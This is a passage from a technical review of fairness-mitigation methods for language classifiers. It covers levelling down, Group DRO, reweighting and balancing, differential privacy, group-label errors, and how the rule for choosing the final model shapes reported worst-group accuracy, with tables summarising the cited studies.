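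Lowering the better-served group's recall never helps to meet this condition. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on income data by setting a minimum share of each group that must receive a positive decision. As they raised the minimum, the lower group's share rose until it matched the other's, and then both rose together. The resulting classifier is typically less accurate than one trained for parity with the same degree of equality.

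Requiring a minimum recall also has a drawback for the group it protects, because the classifier meets the requirement by labelling more people positive, including people who should be negative. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this drawback and ask for extra resources to follow up, such as more frequent screening of the patients flagged.

### When a gain for one group must cost another

On a graph with group 1's accuracy on the horizontal axis and group 2's on the vertical axis, each classifier is a point and the diagonal marks equal accuracy. An ordinary classifier that scores 90 on group 1 and 70 on group 2 lies below the diagonal. If a method moves the point up and to the right, both groups gain. If it moves the point down and to the left, both lose. If it moves the point up and to the left, group 2 gains and group 1 loses. The point can get closer to the diagonal in all three cases,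 so a smaller gap alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

The classifiers that a developer could build with a given model and dataset fill a region of the graph. Its upper right edge is a Pareto frontier, where a classifier can't improve for one group without getting worse for the other. If a classifier is inside the region, the developer could build another that is better for both groups.

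Suppose that comments containing a certain slang word are insults 80% of the time in group 1 and friendly 80% of the time in group 2, and that the word is the classifier's only input. If the classifier flags all of these comments, its accuracy on them is 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 2. Flagging none of them reverses the two figures, and flagging a random half gives 50% for both. Group 1 loses a point for every point group 2 gains, because the word alone doesn't distinguish insults from friendly comments. But if the rest of the comment shows which meaning the writer intended, a model that uses the full text can reach 80% or more for both groups.

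Letting the classifier treat each group separately has a similar effect. Each group's accuracy then has its own maximum, so the region becomes a rectangle whose upper right corner is best for both groups. If the maximums differ, that corner is off the diagonal, and lowering group 1's accuracy to reach the diagonal does not help group 2. The groups conflict when they share something limited, such as a single cut-off, the capacity of a small model or a labelling budget.

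Ordinary fine-tuned models often fall short of the best achievable trade-off between fairness and performance. Training minimises a loss, but researchers report accuracy or F1, and the model with the lowest loss may not score best on those measures. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software toolkit for fair classification, gives this as the usual reason why some improvements in fairness don't seem to reduce performance. A method that improves results for every group may therefore be correcting a poorly tuned baseline.

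### Who gained in the biography experiments

Zhu and colleagues propose a test called xGAP-Debias. A method passes if it narrows the gap substantially and leaves the group that did worse before mitigation no worse off. A stricter version also requires that the other group loses nothing. They applied the test to four methods:

- an adjustment for equal opportunity, based on work by Hardt and colleagues;
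- decoupled classifiers, which means training a separate one for each gender;
- counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of the biographies with gendered words swapped;
- INLP, which projects gender directions out of the representation.

They conclude that debiasing reduced performance for every group, including those it was meant to protect. This is clearly true of two methods. The equal-opportunity adjustment lowered the overall true positive rate by about 7 points for both women and men, and INLP lowered it by just under 2. The losses were much smaller with counterfactual augmentation, at 0.02 points for women and 0.19 for men, while the gap fell from 15.7 to 14.2. Decoupled classifiers barely changed the rates or the gap.

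The overall rates also don't show the large differences between occupations. The next table sorts the 28 occupations by who gained, using the rates Zhu and colleagues report for each. The worse-served gender is the one with the lower rate before mitigation, such as men among dietitians and women among surgeons. The last column gives the lowest rate among the 56 combinations of occupation and gender, which was 6.5% before mitigation.

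| Method | Both gained | Only the worse-served gender gained | Only the better-served gender gained | Neither gained | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 0 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 11.7% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 8 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 11.9% |
| INLP | 7 | 6 | 0 | 15 | 18.4% |

The claim that debiasing harms everyone is too strong, since the worse-served gender gained in 52 of the 112 cases. In another 52, neither gender gained. Many of the changes are small, especially for decoupled classifiers, and INLP's rates for a single occupation often varied by 5 to 10 points between runs.

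The rate in the lowest cell, which was male paralegals before mitigation, rose under three of the four methods. The rates for male paralegals are consistent with a test set containing 62 of them, of whom the original classifier found 4. Counterfactual augmentation raised this to about 7 and INLP to about 11, and both methods also found more of the women paralegals. The equal-opportunity adjustment found 15 of the men, but the rate for women fell from 35.3% to 11.7%, making them the new lowest cell. Judged only by the lowest cell's rate, all three methods would count as successes.

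These experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear model, as the classifier, so they don't show what happens when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model.

### Smaller groups and hidden losses

Combining several attributes produces many small groups, and results for the worst-served group can get much worse with little effect on the overall score. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on a frozen BERT to recognise anxiety in people's written answers. Groups combined gender, race, age and income. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was between 61% and 63% for every method. The table shows the false positive rates of the best-served and worst-served groups, where lower is better. FairGrad adjusts each group's weight during training according to how fairly the model treats it, and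 Fair MixUp uses blends of examples from different groups.

| Method | Best-served group | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27% | 50% |
| Adversarial removal | 28% | 53% |
| FairGrad | 33% | 59% |
| INLP | 27% | 49% |
| Fair MixUp | 30% | 61% |

FairGrad and Fair MixUp did clearly worse for the worst-served group. The changes under the other two methods were within the variation between runs. The gap also grew under three of the four methods, so on this dataset those three neither narrowed the gap nor improved results for the worst-served group.

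Maheshwari and colleagues found that, across their datasets, mitigation mostly helped the worst-served group when they divided people by one or two attributes. With three or more, its advantage over ordinary training largely disappeared. They suggest this is because each group then has too few training examples.

They also propose a fairness measure that is meant to expose levelling down. With $m_w$ and $m_b$ for the scores of the worst-served and best-served groups, it is

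$$\alpha\,(1 - m_w) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1 - m_b}{1 - m_w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between absolute and relative performance and lower values are supposed to be fairer. The first term is the worst-served group's error rate, which makes sense. But the second reaches its maximum, 1, when both groups have the same error rate, so the formula counts equality against a model. Their published results match the formula as printed. Reporting the worst-group score next to the gap is simpler and avoids the problem.

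### The same gap, different errors

Delaney and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. A second classifier predicts the group, and the developer chooses the cut-offs using validation data. They compared this method with several training methods on BERT, using hateful tweets grouped by gender and toxic comments grouped by religion. In the table, the cut-offs maximise F1 while keeping the gap in true positive rates below 5 points on the validation data. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy.

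| Data and method | F1 | Gap | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.8 | 21.4 | 27% | 1% |
| Tweets, equal-opportunity penalty | 32.0 | 13.2 | 20% | 1% |
| Tweets, counterfactual augmentation | 43.2 | 16.0 | 30% | 1% |
| Tweets, separate cut-offs | 44.6 | 2.1 | 48% | 10% |
| Comments, ordinary fine-tuning | 42.1 | 7.3 | 75% | 25% |
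| Comments, separate cut-offs | 44.4 | 3.8 | 49% | 10% |

On tweets, separate cut-offs helped the worse-served gender. Ordinary fine-tuning can't have caught more than 27% of that gender's hateful tweets, since 27% is the average for both genders. With separate cut-offs, the gap was 2.1 points and the rate must be at least 46% for each gender, but there were ten times as many false flags. The equal-opportunity penalty also narrowed the gap, but it caught fewer hateful tweets overall. It also caught fewer for the worse-served gender, unless the other gender accounts for about nine tenths of the hateful tweets.

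On comments, separate cut-offs again raised F1 and roughly halved the gap. But this time the classifier caught far fewer toxic comments, and the gaps are small enough that the share caught must have fallen for every religion. The share of harmless comments wrongly flagged also fell, from 25% to 10%. A platform worried about abuse would see this as levelling down, while one worried about censorship might welcome it. F1 and the gap improved on both tweets and comments, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

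### Group DRO with privacy noise

Differential privacy protects the people whose texts a model trains on. It limits how much adding or removing any one person's record can change the probability of any training result:

$$P(\text{result} \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{result} \mid D') + \delta$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stricter privacy. In training, the developer caps each example's influence on an update and adds random noise. This tends to hurt small groups most, because the model has fewer examples to learn their patterns from despite the noise.

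*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) combined this noise with Group DRO, which trains on the highest group loss. In one task, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified blog posts as being about technology or the arts. The four groups were younger and older men and women. Another task was to recognise blond hair in photographs, where blond men are rare. Strict privacy means an $\varepsilon$ of about 1. The score is F1 for blogs and accuracy for photographs.

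| Data | Privacy | Ordinary training: score | Gap | Group DRO: score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | None | 0.699 | 0.108 | 0.692 | 0.078 |
| Blogs | Strict | 0.648 | 0.136 | 0.630 | 0.077 |
| Photographs | None | 0.954 | 0.556 | 0.953 | 0.514 |
| Photographs | Strict | 0.932 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.056 |

On blogs, without privacy, Group DRO cut the gap by more than a quarter and lowered overall F1 by only 0.007. If the overall score lies midway between the best and worst groups both with and without Group DRO, the worst-served group's F1 would have risen by a little under 0.01, a real but very small benefit.

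A large drop in average accuracy can come with a gain for the worst-served group, as it did on the photographs. With Group DRO and strict privacy, overall accuracy was 0.873 and the gap was 0.056, so every group scored at least 0.817. Without privacy, the gap was 0.514, so the worst group scored at most 0.486. The worst group's accuracy therefore rose by at least 33 points, while average accuracy fell by 8.

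On American product reviews, Group DRO's F1 fell from 0.899 without privacy to 0.342 with strict privacy, compared with 0.666 for ordinary training under the same privacy. Giving every review the same label would yield a macro-F1 of 0.333 on an evenly split test set, so the model had probably learned almost nothing. Yet Hansen and colleagues count this dataset among the four out of five on which strict privacy narrowed Group DRO's gap, even though no group of reviewers can have benefited.

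Hansen and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the noise acting as regularisation. It stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly, a condition Group DRO needs to work. This explanation fits the photograph results well, but on the American reviews, their smallest text dataset with about 29,000 training examples, the noise seems to have kept the model from learning the task. On the British reviews, with about 74,000 examples, Group DRO still reached 0.820 under strict privacy.

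### What could justify a loss

Some people hold that equal error rates matter in themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, who see "no obvious reason" why some people should face more prediction errors than others. In court, people who bear more of the risk of error because of their gender or origin have grounds for complaint even if the tool's average accuracy is high. Where people compete, as female and male surgeons do for recruiters' attention, narrowing the gap can help the group that was behind even if its own score stays the same.

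But someone who valued only equality would have to prefer the teacher classifier that got worse for both genders. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such cases to Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when it had to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure gave Black residents no access to a pool and made clear that the city preferred closing its pools to integrating them.

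Levelling down can also be a temporary way to press for improvement. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, which put pressure on the state to let them. Similarly, a developer could hold back a classifier, or make it worse for the largest group of customers, until the company pays for better data on the groups it serves badly. This defence holds only if someone then makes the improvement, so it doesn't cover a company that deploys the worse classifier permanently and reports a smaller gap.

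A loss of average accuracy is easier to defend when the worse-served group gains from it. In the surgeon example at the start of this section, about 15% of surgeons in the data are women. Among 1,000 surgeons, INLP would find about 10 more women and 35 fewer men, raising women's share of those found from 9.3% to 11.4%. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how much extra weight the women's disadvantage deserves, which reasonable people can disagree about. The levelling-down objection has little force here, unless another method could find the 10 extra women without missing the 35 men.

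Biased test labels can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 comments in African-American English, of which 100 are toxic, and annotators have wrongly marked another 90 as toxic. A classifier that copies the annotators scores 100%, and one that is right about every comment scores 91%. Mitigation that turned the first classifier into the second would seem to lower this group's accuracy by 9 points, but it would actually stop 90 harmless comments from being flagged.

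This reply is plausible for toxicity, where the labels are people's judgements. It is much weaker for the biographies, because the occupation label comes from the biography's own first sentence. Biased labels can also make a method look better than it is, since a higher score for the worst-served group may only mean that the classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes. To tell which is happening, researchers need a test set whose labels have been rechecked, ideally by people who know the dialect.

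## Why do the methods fail where they fail?

Two causes of failure have good experimental support. A large model can fit its training examples so closely that reweighting them has little effect, and developers often balance or protect groups that have little to do with the errors. Unreliable estimates of the gap and unreliable labels probably matter too, but most of the evidence for them comes from theory, images or tables of personal data.

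### When there is no loss left to reweight

Reweighting methods minimise a weighted sum of group losses, $\sum_g w_g R_g$. If the model fits every training example, each $R_g$ is close to zero, and so is the sum, whatever the weights. Suppose that late in training one group has a loss of 0.002 and another a loss of 0.010. If Group DRO starts from equal weights with a step size of 0.01, a thousand updates move the weights only to 0.48 and 0.52. Even a weight of 0.99 on the second group would change the model little, because examples it already fits barely affect the updates. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves a related result for linear classifiers that can fit all their training data, showing that training still drives the loss to zero as long as the weights settle at positive values.

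Sagawa and colleagues showed the effect with BERT on the sentence-pair task described earlier.

| Training | Method | Worst cell, training data | Worst cell, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| | Group DRO | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Stopped early | Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| | Group DRO | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

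Group DRO gained less than a point in the worst cell without early stopping and almost 12 points with it. Early stopping did not help ordinary fine-tuning. A model that trains only briefly can't fit every example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. Ordinary fine-tuning favours common examples, while Group DRO favours whichever cell has the highest loss.

A stronger penalty on the size of the model's weights can have the same effect as early stopping. On photographs of celebrities, it raised Group DRO's worst-cell accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%. But it didn't help BERT, the language model, whereas early stopping did. The Waterbirds images were an exception to the general pattern. Group DRO scored 76.9% in the worst cell there and ordinary training 60.0%, although both fitted the training data perfectly. The weights Group DRO puts on each cell probably made a difference early in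 training, before the losses vanished.

As Sagawa and colleagues note, developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few epochs. This limits the problem, which is most likely to matter with small datasets, long training runs or methods that repeat rare examples many times.

### Balancing that backfires

Balancing toxic and harmless comments produced most of the improvement on online comments, but the benefit can disappear if training continues too long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for 20 epochs without early stopping. They measured performance on the worst of four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any listed identity. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost 8 to 1, and they compared three ways to correct this: balanced sampling (which they call upsampling),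 reweighting (upweighting) and downsampling (subsetting).

With upsampling and upweighting, accuracy in the worst cell collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the model overfits the smaller of the two toxic cells. Only 30,515 of the 269,038 training comments are toxic, and the smaller cell, toxic comments that mention no identity, has 12,731. With upsampling, the model trains on each toxic comment about 88 times over 20 epochs, and on each harmless one about 11 times.

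They didn't test this explanation directly, but two of their results fit it. First, well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which would also reconcile the collapse with the gain of about 10 points from class reweighting in other experiments. Second, a compromise that repeats toxic comments less did better than any of the three methods, with 77.6% accuracy in the worst cell. It discards harmless comments until they outnumber toxic ones by 3 to 1, then upsamples, so the model trains on each toxic comment three times as often as each harmless one, instead of almost eight times.

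Subsetting avoids the repetition but can remove examples that the model needs. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and only 184 of them appear against water. Cutting landbirds to the size of the smaller class leaves about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy falls. The comment dataset doesn't have this problem, because 38% of its harmless comments mention an identity.

Group DRO can also end up favouring a common group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) used DistilBERT on Civil Comments, and the "background" group of comments kept 83% of the group weight even after the researchers cut the step size to a tenth. This is probably because a group's weight grows only when the group appears in a batch. If background comments have a loss of 0.2 in every batch, and comments about a rare identity have a loss of 0.6 in one batch out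 of ten, the losses over ten batches add up to 2.0 and 0.6. The background group then gains weight more than three times as fast, even though it is easier. The researchers expect that sampling more comments about each identity would help. Batches with equal numbers from each group, which Chalkidis and colleagues used for the court cases, avoid the problem.

### Reweighting the wrong groups

A shortcut unrelated to what distinguishes two groups can cause a gap between them, as in the chest X-ray case described earlier, where drains and wires caused the gap between the sexes. Alloula and colleagues built datasets that reproduce this situation, so they knew the true cause of each gap.

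Each dataset has a label and two yes-or-no attributes. The visible attribute splits the data into two groups between which a developer would notice a gap. The shortcut attribute matches the label for 95% of training examples in one of these groups and 80% in the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of label and attributes are equally common, so the shortcut doesn't predict the label. For the comments, the label is toxicity, the shortcut attribute is whether the comment mentions gender, and the visible attribute is whether it mentions religion. The other three datasets consist of handwritten digits, chest X-rays and photographs of celebrities.

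After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT was 88.6% accurate on comments that still contained the shortcut, with a 9.5-point gap between the two religion groups. On the test comments, accuracy fell to 72.6% and the gap to 0.6 points. The shortcut had caused the gap, but a developer who saw only the first result would probably have balanced the data by religion.

Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models to compare different groupings, using up to 15 groupings with each of four methods: Group DRO, balanced sampling, a model with a separate last layer for each group, and a method that aligns the groups' representations. The next table gives averages over the four datasets for the first two methods. Accuracy and gap refer to the visible groups, and the last column is explained below.

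| Groups used in training | Accuracy of the worse-served group | Gap | Divergence from the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 | 0.527 |
| Visible attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 | 0.527 |
| Visible attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 | 0.527 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 | 0.527 |
| Shortcut attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 | 0.113 |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 | 0 |

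Grouping by the visible attribute did no better than grouping at random, while grouping by the shortcut raised accuracy by more than 7 points and halved the gap. Alloula and colleagues describe such visible-attribute groupings as harmful, but the average loss of about a point is smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence that these groupings didn't help is firmer than the evidence that they did harm.

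The comments show the same pattern. When the groups were defined by gender and toxicity, accuracy for the worse-served religion group rose from 72.6% to 79.0% with Group DRO and to 77.3% with balanced sampling. When the groups were defined by religion, it was 72.1% with Group DRO and 68.5% with balanced sampling. The row labels in the paper's detailed table are out of order, so these figures rely on matching its rows to the published averages. The other two methods helped less overall, and grouping by the visible attribute could make their results much worse.

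Alloula and colleagues explain the results by asking how closely each grouping can make the training data resemble the test data. Let $p_j$ be the share of combination $j$ after reweighting. Since each of the eight combinations makes up an eighth of the test data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that matches their figures is

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

(The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order.) Reweighting the visible groups cannot break the shortcut, because it holds for at least 80% of the examples in each group. When groups are defined by the shortcut attribute and the label, the examples that follow the shortcut form two large groups and the exceptions form two small ones. Giving these four groups equal weight makes the shortcut right exactly half the time. Some divergence remains because most of the exceptions come from one visible group,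 so the shortcut still holds for 73% of examples in the other visible group after balancing.

Groupings with lower divergence tended to have better test performance, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But nearly all the groupings have a divergence close to either 0.527 or 0.113, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between two clusters. Computing the divergence also requires knowing the shortcut and the test distribution, so it is more useful for explaining why a grouping failed than for finding one that works.

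Mitigation can fail even with the right attribute if the training groups are not also split by label. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify tweets as normal, abusive, hateful or spam. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of dialect and label, after merging very small groups. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 34.3%. When the training groups were defined by both dialect and label, Group DRO reached 56.0% and balanced sampling 55.4%, though average accuracy fell from 79.7% to between 70% and 72%. When they were defined by dialect alone, Group DRO reached only 35.2%, and balanced sampling did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, at 26.1%.

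The label counts may explain the failure. About 60% of the tweets in African American English are labeled "abusive" and 21% "normal", while 65% of the white-aligned tweets are labeled "normal". Sampling all four dialects equally doubles the share of tweets in African American English. Almost three of these are labeled "abusive" for every one labeled "normal", so the model gets more evidence for the association that causes the errors, between the dialect and the "abusive" label.

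Zhou and colleagues' remedy also raises the weights of the hardest examples within each group. When examples were grouped by dialect alone, it reached 48.4% in the worst cell but lowered average accuracy by almost 8 points. Chalkidis and colleagues grouped their court cases by attribute alone, so the same problem may have contributed to their poor results. Rerunning their benchmark with cases grouped by both attribute and outcome would test this.

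### Fairness constraints that don't generalise

A method that penalises the gap between groups has to estimate it from training examples. If a group has few examples, part of the estimated gap is due to chance, so removing the estimated gap in training may not reduce the gap on new data.

*Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) tested three methods on nine tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income or loan defaults. One method reweights the training examples, and the other two change some of a trained classifier's predictions. The researchers repeated training and testing on 100 different splits of each task's data, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. The same method often made the classifier fairer on some splits of a dataset and less fair on others. On four of the nine tasks, no method came close to perfect fairness, and accuracy usually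 fell.

Their theorem shows how the uncertainty depends on group size. For a gap between two groups, with $m$ examples in total, a share $\pi_g$ in group $g$ and a variance of $\sigma_g^2$ within it, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) \approx \frac{\sigma_1^2}{m\,\pi_1} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{m\,\pi_2}$$

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments in both groups, and a developer estimates the gap between the two rates from 1,000 toxic comments. The standard error is 2.5 points if the groups are equally large, but 5.8 points if one group supplies only 50 of the comments. In the second case, an apparent gap of 5 points could easily be chance, yet a strong penalty would still push the classifier to remove it. This may be why applying the same method less strongly gave fairer classifiers in 12 of the 27 combinations of task and method.

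Overfitting probably does not fully explain these results. The reweighting method targets equal rates of positive predictions, and another method targets equal true and false positive rates. Six of the nine tasks used fairness measures based on how often a positive or negative prediction is correct, which neither method directly controls.

In large neural networks, there can also be almost no gap between groups on the training data for the penalty to reduce. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained chest X-ray classifiers with penalties on differences between men and women. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Without a penalty, the gap in AUC was only 0.002 on the training images but 0.047 on the test images. A penalty for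 unequal error rates widened the test gap to 0.087. A penalty for unequal losses narrowed it to 0.028 but widened the gaps between age groups.

Such penalties made almost no difference on roughly 44,700 validation images, where the gap was 0.007 without a penalty, 0.007 with the error-rate penalty and 0.005 with the loss penalty. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the penalties can make a model less fair on new data, but the test set contained only 234 X-rays, so the validation results are better evidence.

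Applying the penalties to held-out images didn't solve the problem, because the network could overfit those images too. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes fine-tuning only the last layer for fairness, which leaves far fewer weights that can overfit.

### Errors in the group labels

Researchers often infer groups from pronouns, names or dialect, and some of these inferences are wrong. Random mistakes seem to do limited damage. When Alloula and colleagues corrupted the labels of the shortcut groups, performance began to fall once more than 10% were wrong. With half the labels corrupted, accuracy for the worse-performing group still averaged 74.1%, compared with 70.5% under ordinary training.

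Systematic mistakes in group labels can completely hide a performance gap between groups. Suppose that a dialect detector recognises 70 of 100 toxic tweets in African American English and labels the other 30 as Standard American English, along with 900 that really are. After mitigation, the toxicity classifier catches 80% of the 70 recognised tweets, 50% of the 30 mislabelled ones and 81% of the 900. It therefore catches 71% of the toxic tweets in African American English and 81% of those in Standard American English, but the rate calculated from the detector's labels is 80% for both groups.

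*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit on how unequally a classifier can treat the true groups when it satisfies a fairness criterion on the recorded groups. It also proposes two training methods that guarantee the criterion for the true groups. In two case studies, these methods did better than an approach that trusted the recorded labels.

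It is unclear how much this matters for tweets. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) cautions that automatically predicted dialects may not match the way racial groups speak. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the predictions correlate strongly with self-reported race. Even so, the predictions could still be systematically wrong for the speakers whose dialect is hardest to detect.

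### Groups with worse labels or harder texts

Sometimes the group labels are right but the task labels are less reliable for one group. If annotators mislabel 15% of one group's comments at random, a classifier can't be expected to score more than 85% against those labels. Even a classifier that predicts the best possible probabilities would have an average loss of about 0.42 on that group, compared with 0.10 on a group with 2% mislabeled. Group DRO would keep adding weight to the first group even though its extra loss comes from labeling errors.

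*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that something like this happened in models that predict whether students will answer their next question correctly. Neither reweighting nor adversarial removal of group information reduced the gaps between groups by more than the variation between training runs, except in one model where a strong adversary also lowered AUC by 13 points. The adversaries could barely detect group membership, so there was little group information to remove. The researchers suspect that some groups have noisier labels and less complete data, but they didn't measure this.

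Texts from one group can also be more varied and therefore harder to learn from. LaBonte and colleagues looked at how widely a fine-tuned model's representations spread within each group. For a given label, let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for the smaller and larger group, which measures the spread in the direction where it is greatest. The ratio

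$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

was above 1 for both labels on CivilComments, even after class balancing. In all three runs, the label with the higher ratio also had the larger accuracy gap between groups. With only two labels and three runs, this is weak evidence that spread causes the gap, but it does show that balancing the classes leaves other differences in place.

### What a developer can check before training

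Developers can spot several of these problems in advance by counting examples. The number of examples in each cell shows how often balancing would repeat them and whether there are enough to estimate a gap. A table of labels by group shows whether giving a group more weight would strengthen an association the developer wants to weaken, as in the dialect case.

Counts can also help predict which groups reweighting will harm. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds in simulations that the harm is greatest for small groups with a higher share of positive labels, and that overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. Suppose that 30% of comments about a small group are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments. Weights that make toxicity equally common in both sets lower the classifier's predicted probability of toxicity for comments about the small group, so it may miss more of the abuse there.

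Checking label quality takes more work but doesn't require training a model. A developer can have several people relabel a sample from each group and compare how often they disagree with the original labels. Comparing inferred groups with self-reported identities for a sample of writers would show whether the inferences are wrong at random or mostly for certain kinds of text.

Finding the right groups usually requires training an ordinary model first and examining its errors. Group size is a poor predictor of which group will do worst, since the smallest group did worst for only 4 of the 10 attributes in the court cases. A developer can test whether a suspected shortcut explains a gap by balancing the validation data for it, as researchers did with the X-rays. Overfitting also appears only during training, when accuracy in the worst group keeps rising on the training data but stalls or falls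 on the validation data.

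## How much do reported gains depend on tuning and measurement?

The rule for choosing the final model can affect worst-group performance more than the training algorithm does. Small test groups and variation between training runs can also shift a reported score by several points. On toxic comment classification, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning are too large for these factors to explain. The evidence for ranking one mitigation method above another is often much weaker.

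### Choosing a model is a form of mitigation

If a developer tries 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and saves the model after each of five epochs, they have 250 models to choose from. Two of these can have nearly the same average accuracy but very different accuracy on the worst group. If the developer uses group labels in the validation data to pick the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, those labels have helped raise that accuracy, even if training didn't use group information.

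Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured the effect of this choice. They compared seven methods on two image datasets and two text datasets, CivilComments and the sentence pairs, using BERT for the text. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, first averaged over the four datasets under two selection rules, and then for CivilComments alone.

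| Method | Four datasets, chosen on worst cell | Four datasets, chosen on average accuracy | Comments, chosen on worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 73.5% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 67.8% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Class downsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Cell-balanced sampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 72.0% |
| Cell downsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 71.8% |
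| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 69.9% |

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy raises the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 15.6 points, enough to beat Group DRO selected by average accuracy. Group DRO's gain over ordinary training is 7.0 points when both are selected by worst-group accuracy, but 22.6 points when ordinary training is selected by average accuracy instead.

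On the comments, five of the six alternatives still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6 to 11 points with the same tuning budget and selection rule, but some of these gains depend on careful tuning. Across the five best settings for class-balanced sampling, accuracy in the worst cell ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, so a slightly unlucky choice of settings would have left it below ordinary fine-tuning. The methods that use group labels in training varied by less than two points across their five best settings.

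Published comparisons don't always treat methods equally. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) selects Group DRO models by worst-group validation accuracy and all others by average accuracy, because it uses Group DRO as an upper limit for methods that lack group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also treats methods differently, tuning its group-based baselines on worst-group accuracy but giving its ordinary neural network fixed settings from earlier work. Park and colleagues, by contrast, ran a random search for every method and used group labels to choose every final model. SubpopBench can select models without group labels by using worst-class accuracy.

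### Four methods and seven selection rules

Selection is harder when a researcher cares about both accuracy and the gap between groups, because the most accurate model rarely has the smallest gap. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues describe one way to combine the two, called distance to the optimum (DTO). With $P$ for accuracy and $F$ for a fairness score that equals 1 when there is no gap, it is

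$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(1-P)^2 + (1-F)^2}$$

and lower is better. They used it to compare four methods on biographies, with groups that combine gender and economic status (whether the person comes from a wealthy country). The methods are INLP, adversarial removal, diverse adversaries, and an augmented adversary that also receives the correct label. For each method they chose models by seven different rules on validation data. The table gives the DTO of the chosen models on the test data, multiplied by 100.

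| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | Adversarial removal | Diverse adversaries | Augmented adversary | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | Augmented |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | Augmented |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | Augmented |
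| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | Diverse |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | Diverse |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | Adversarial removal |

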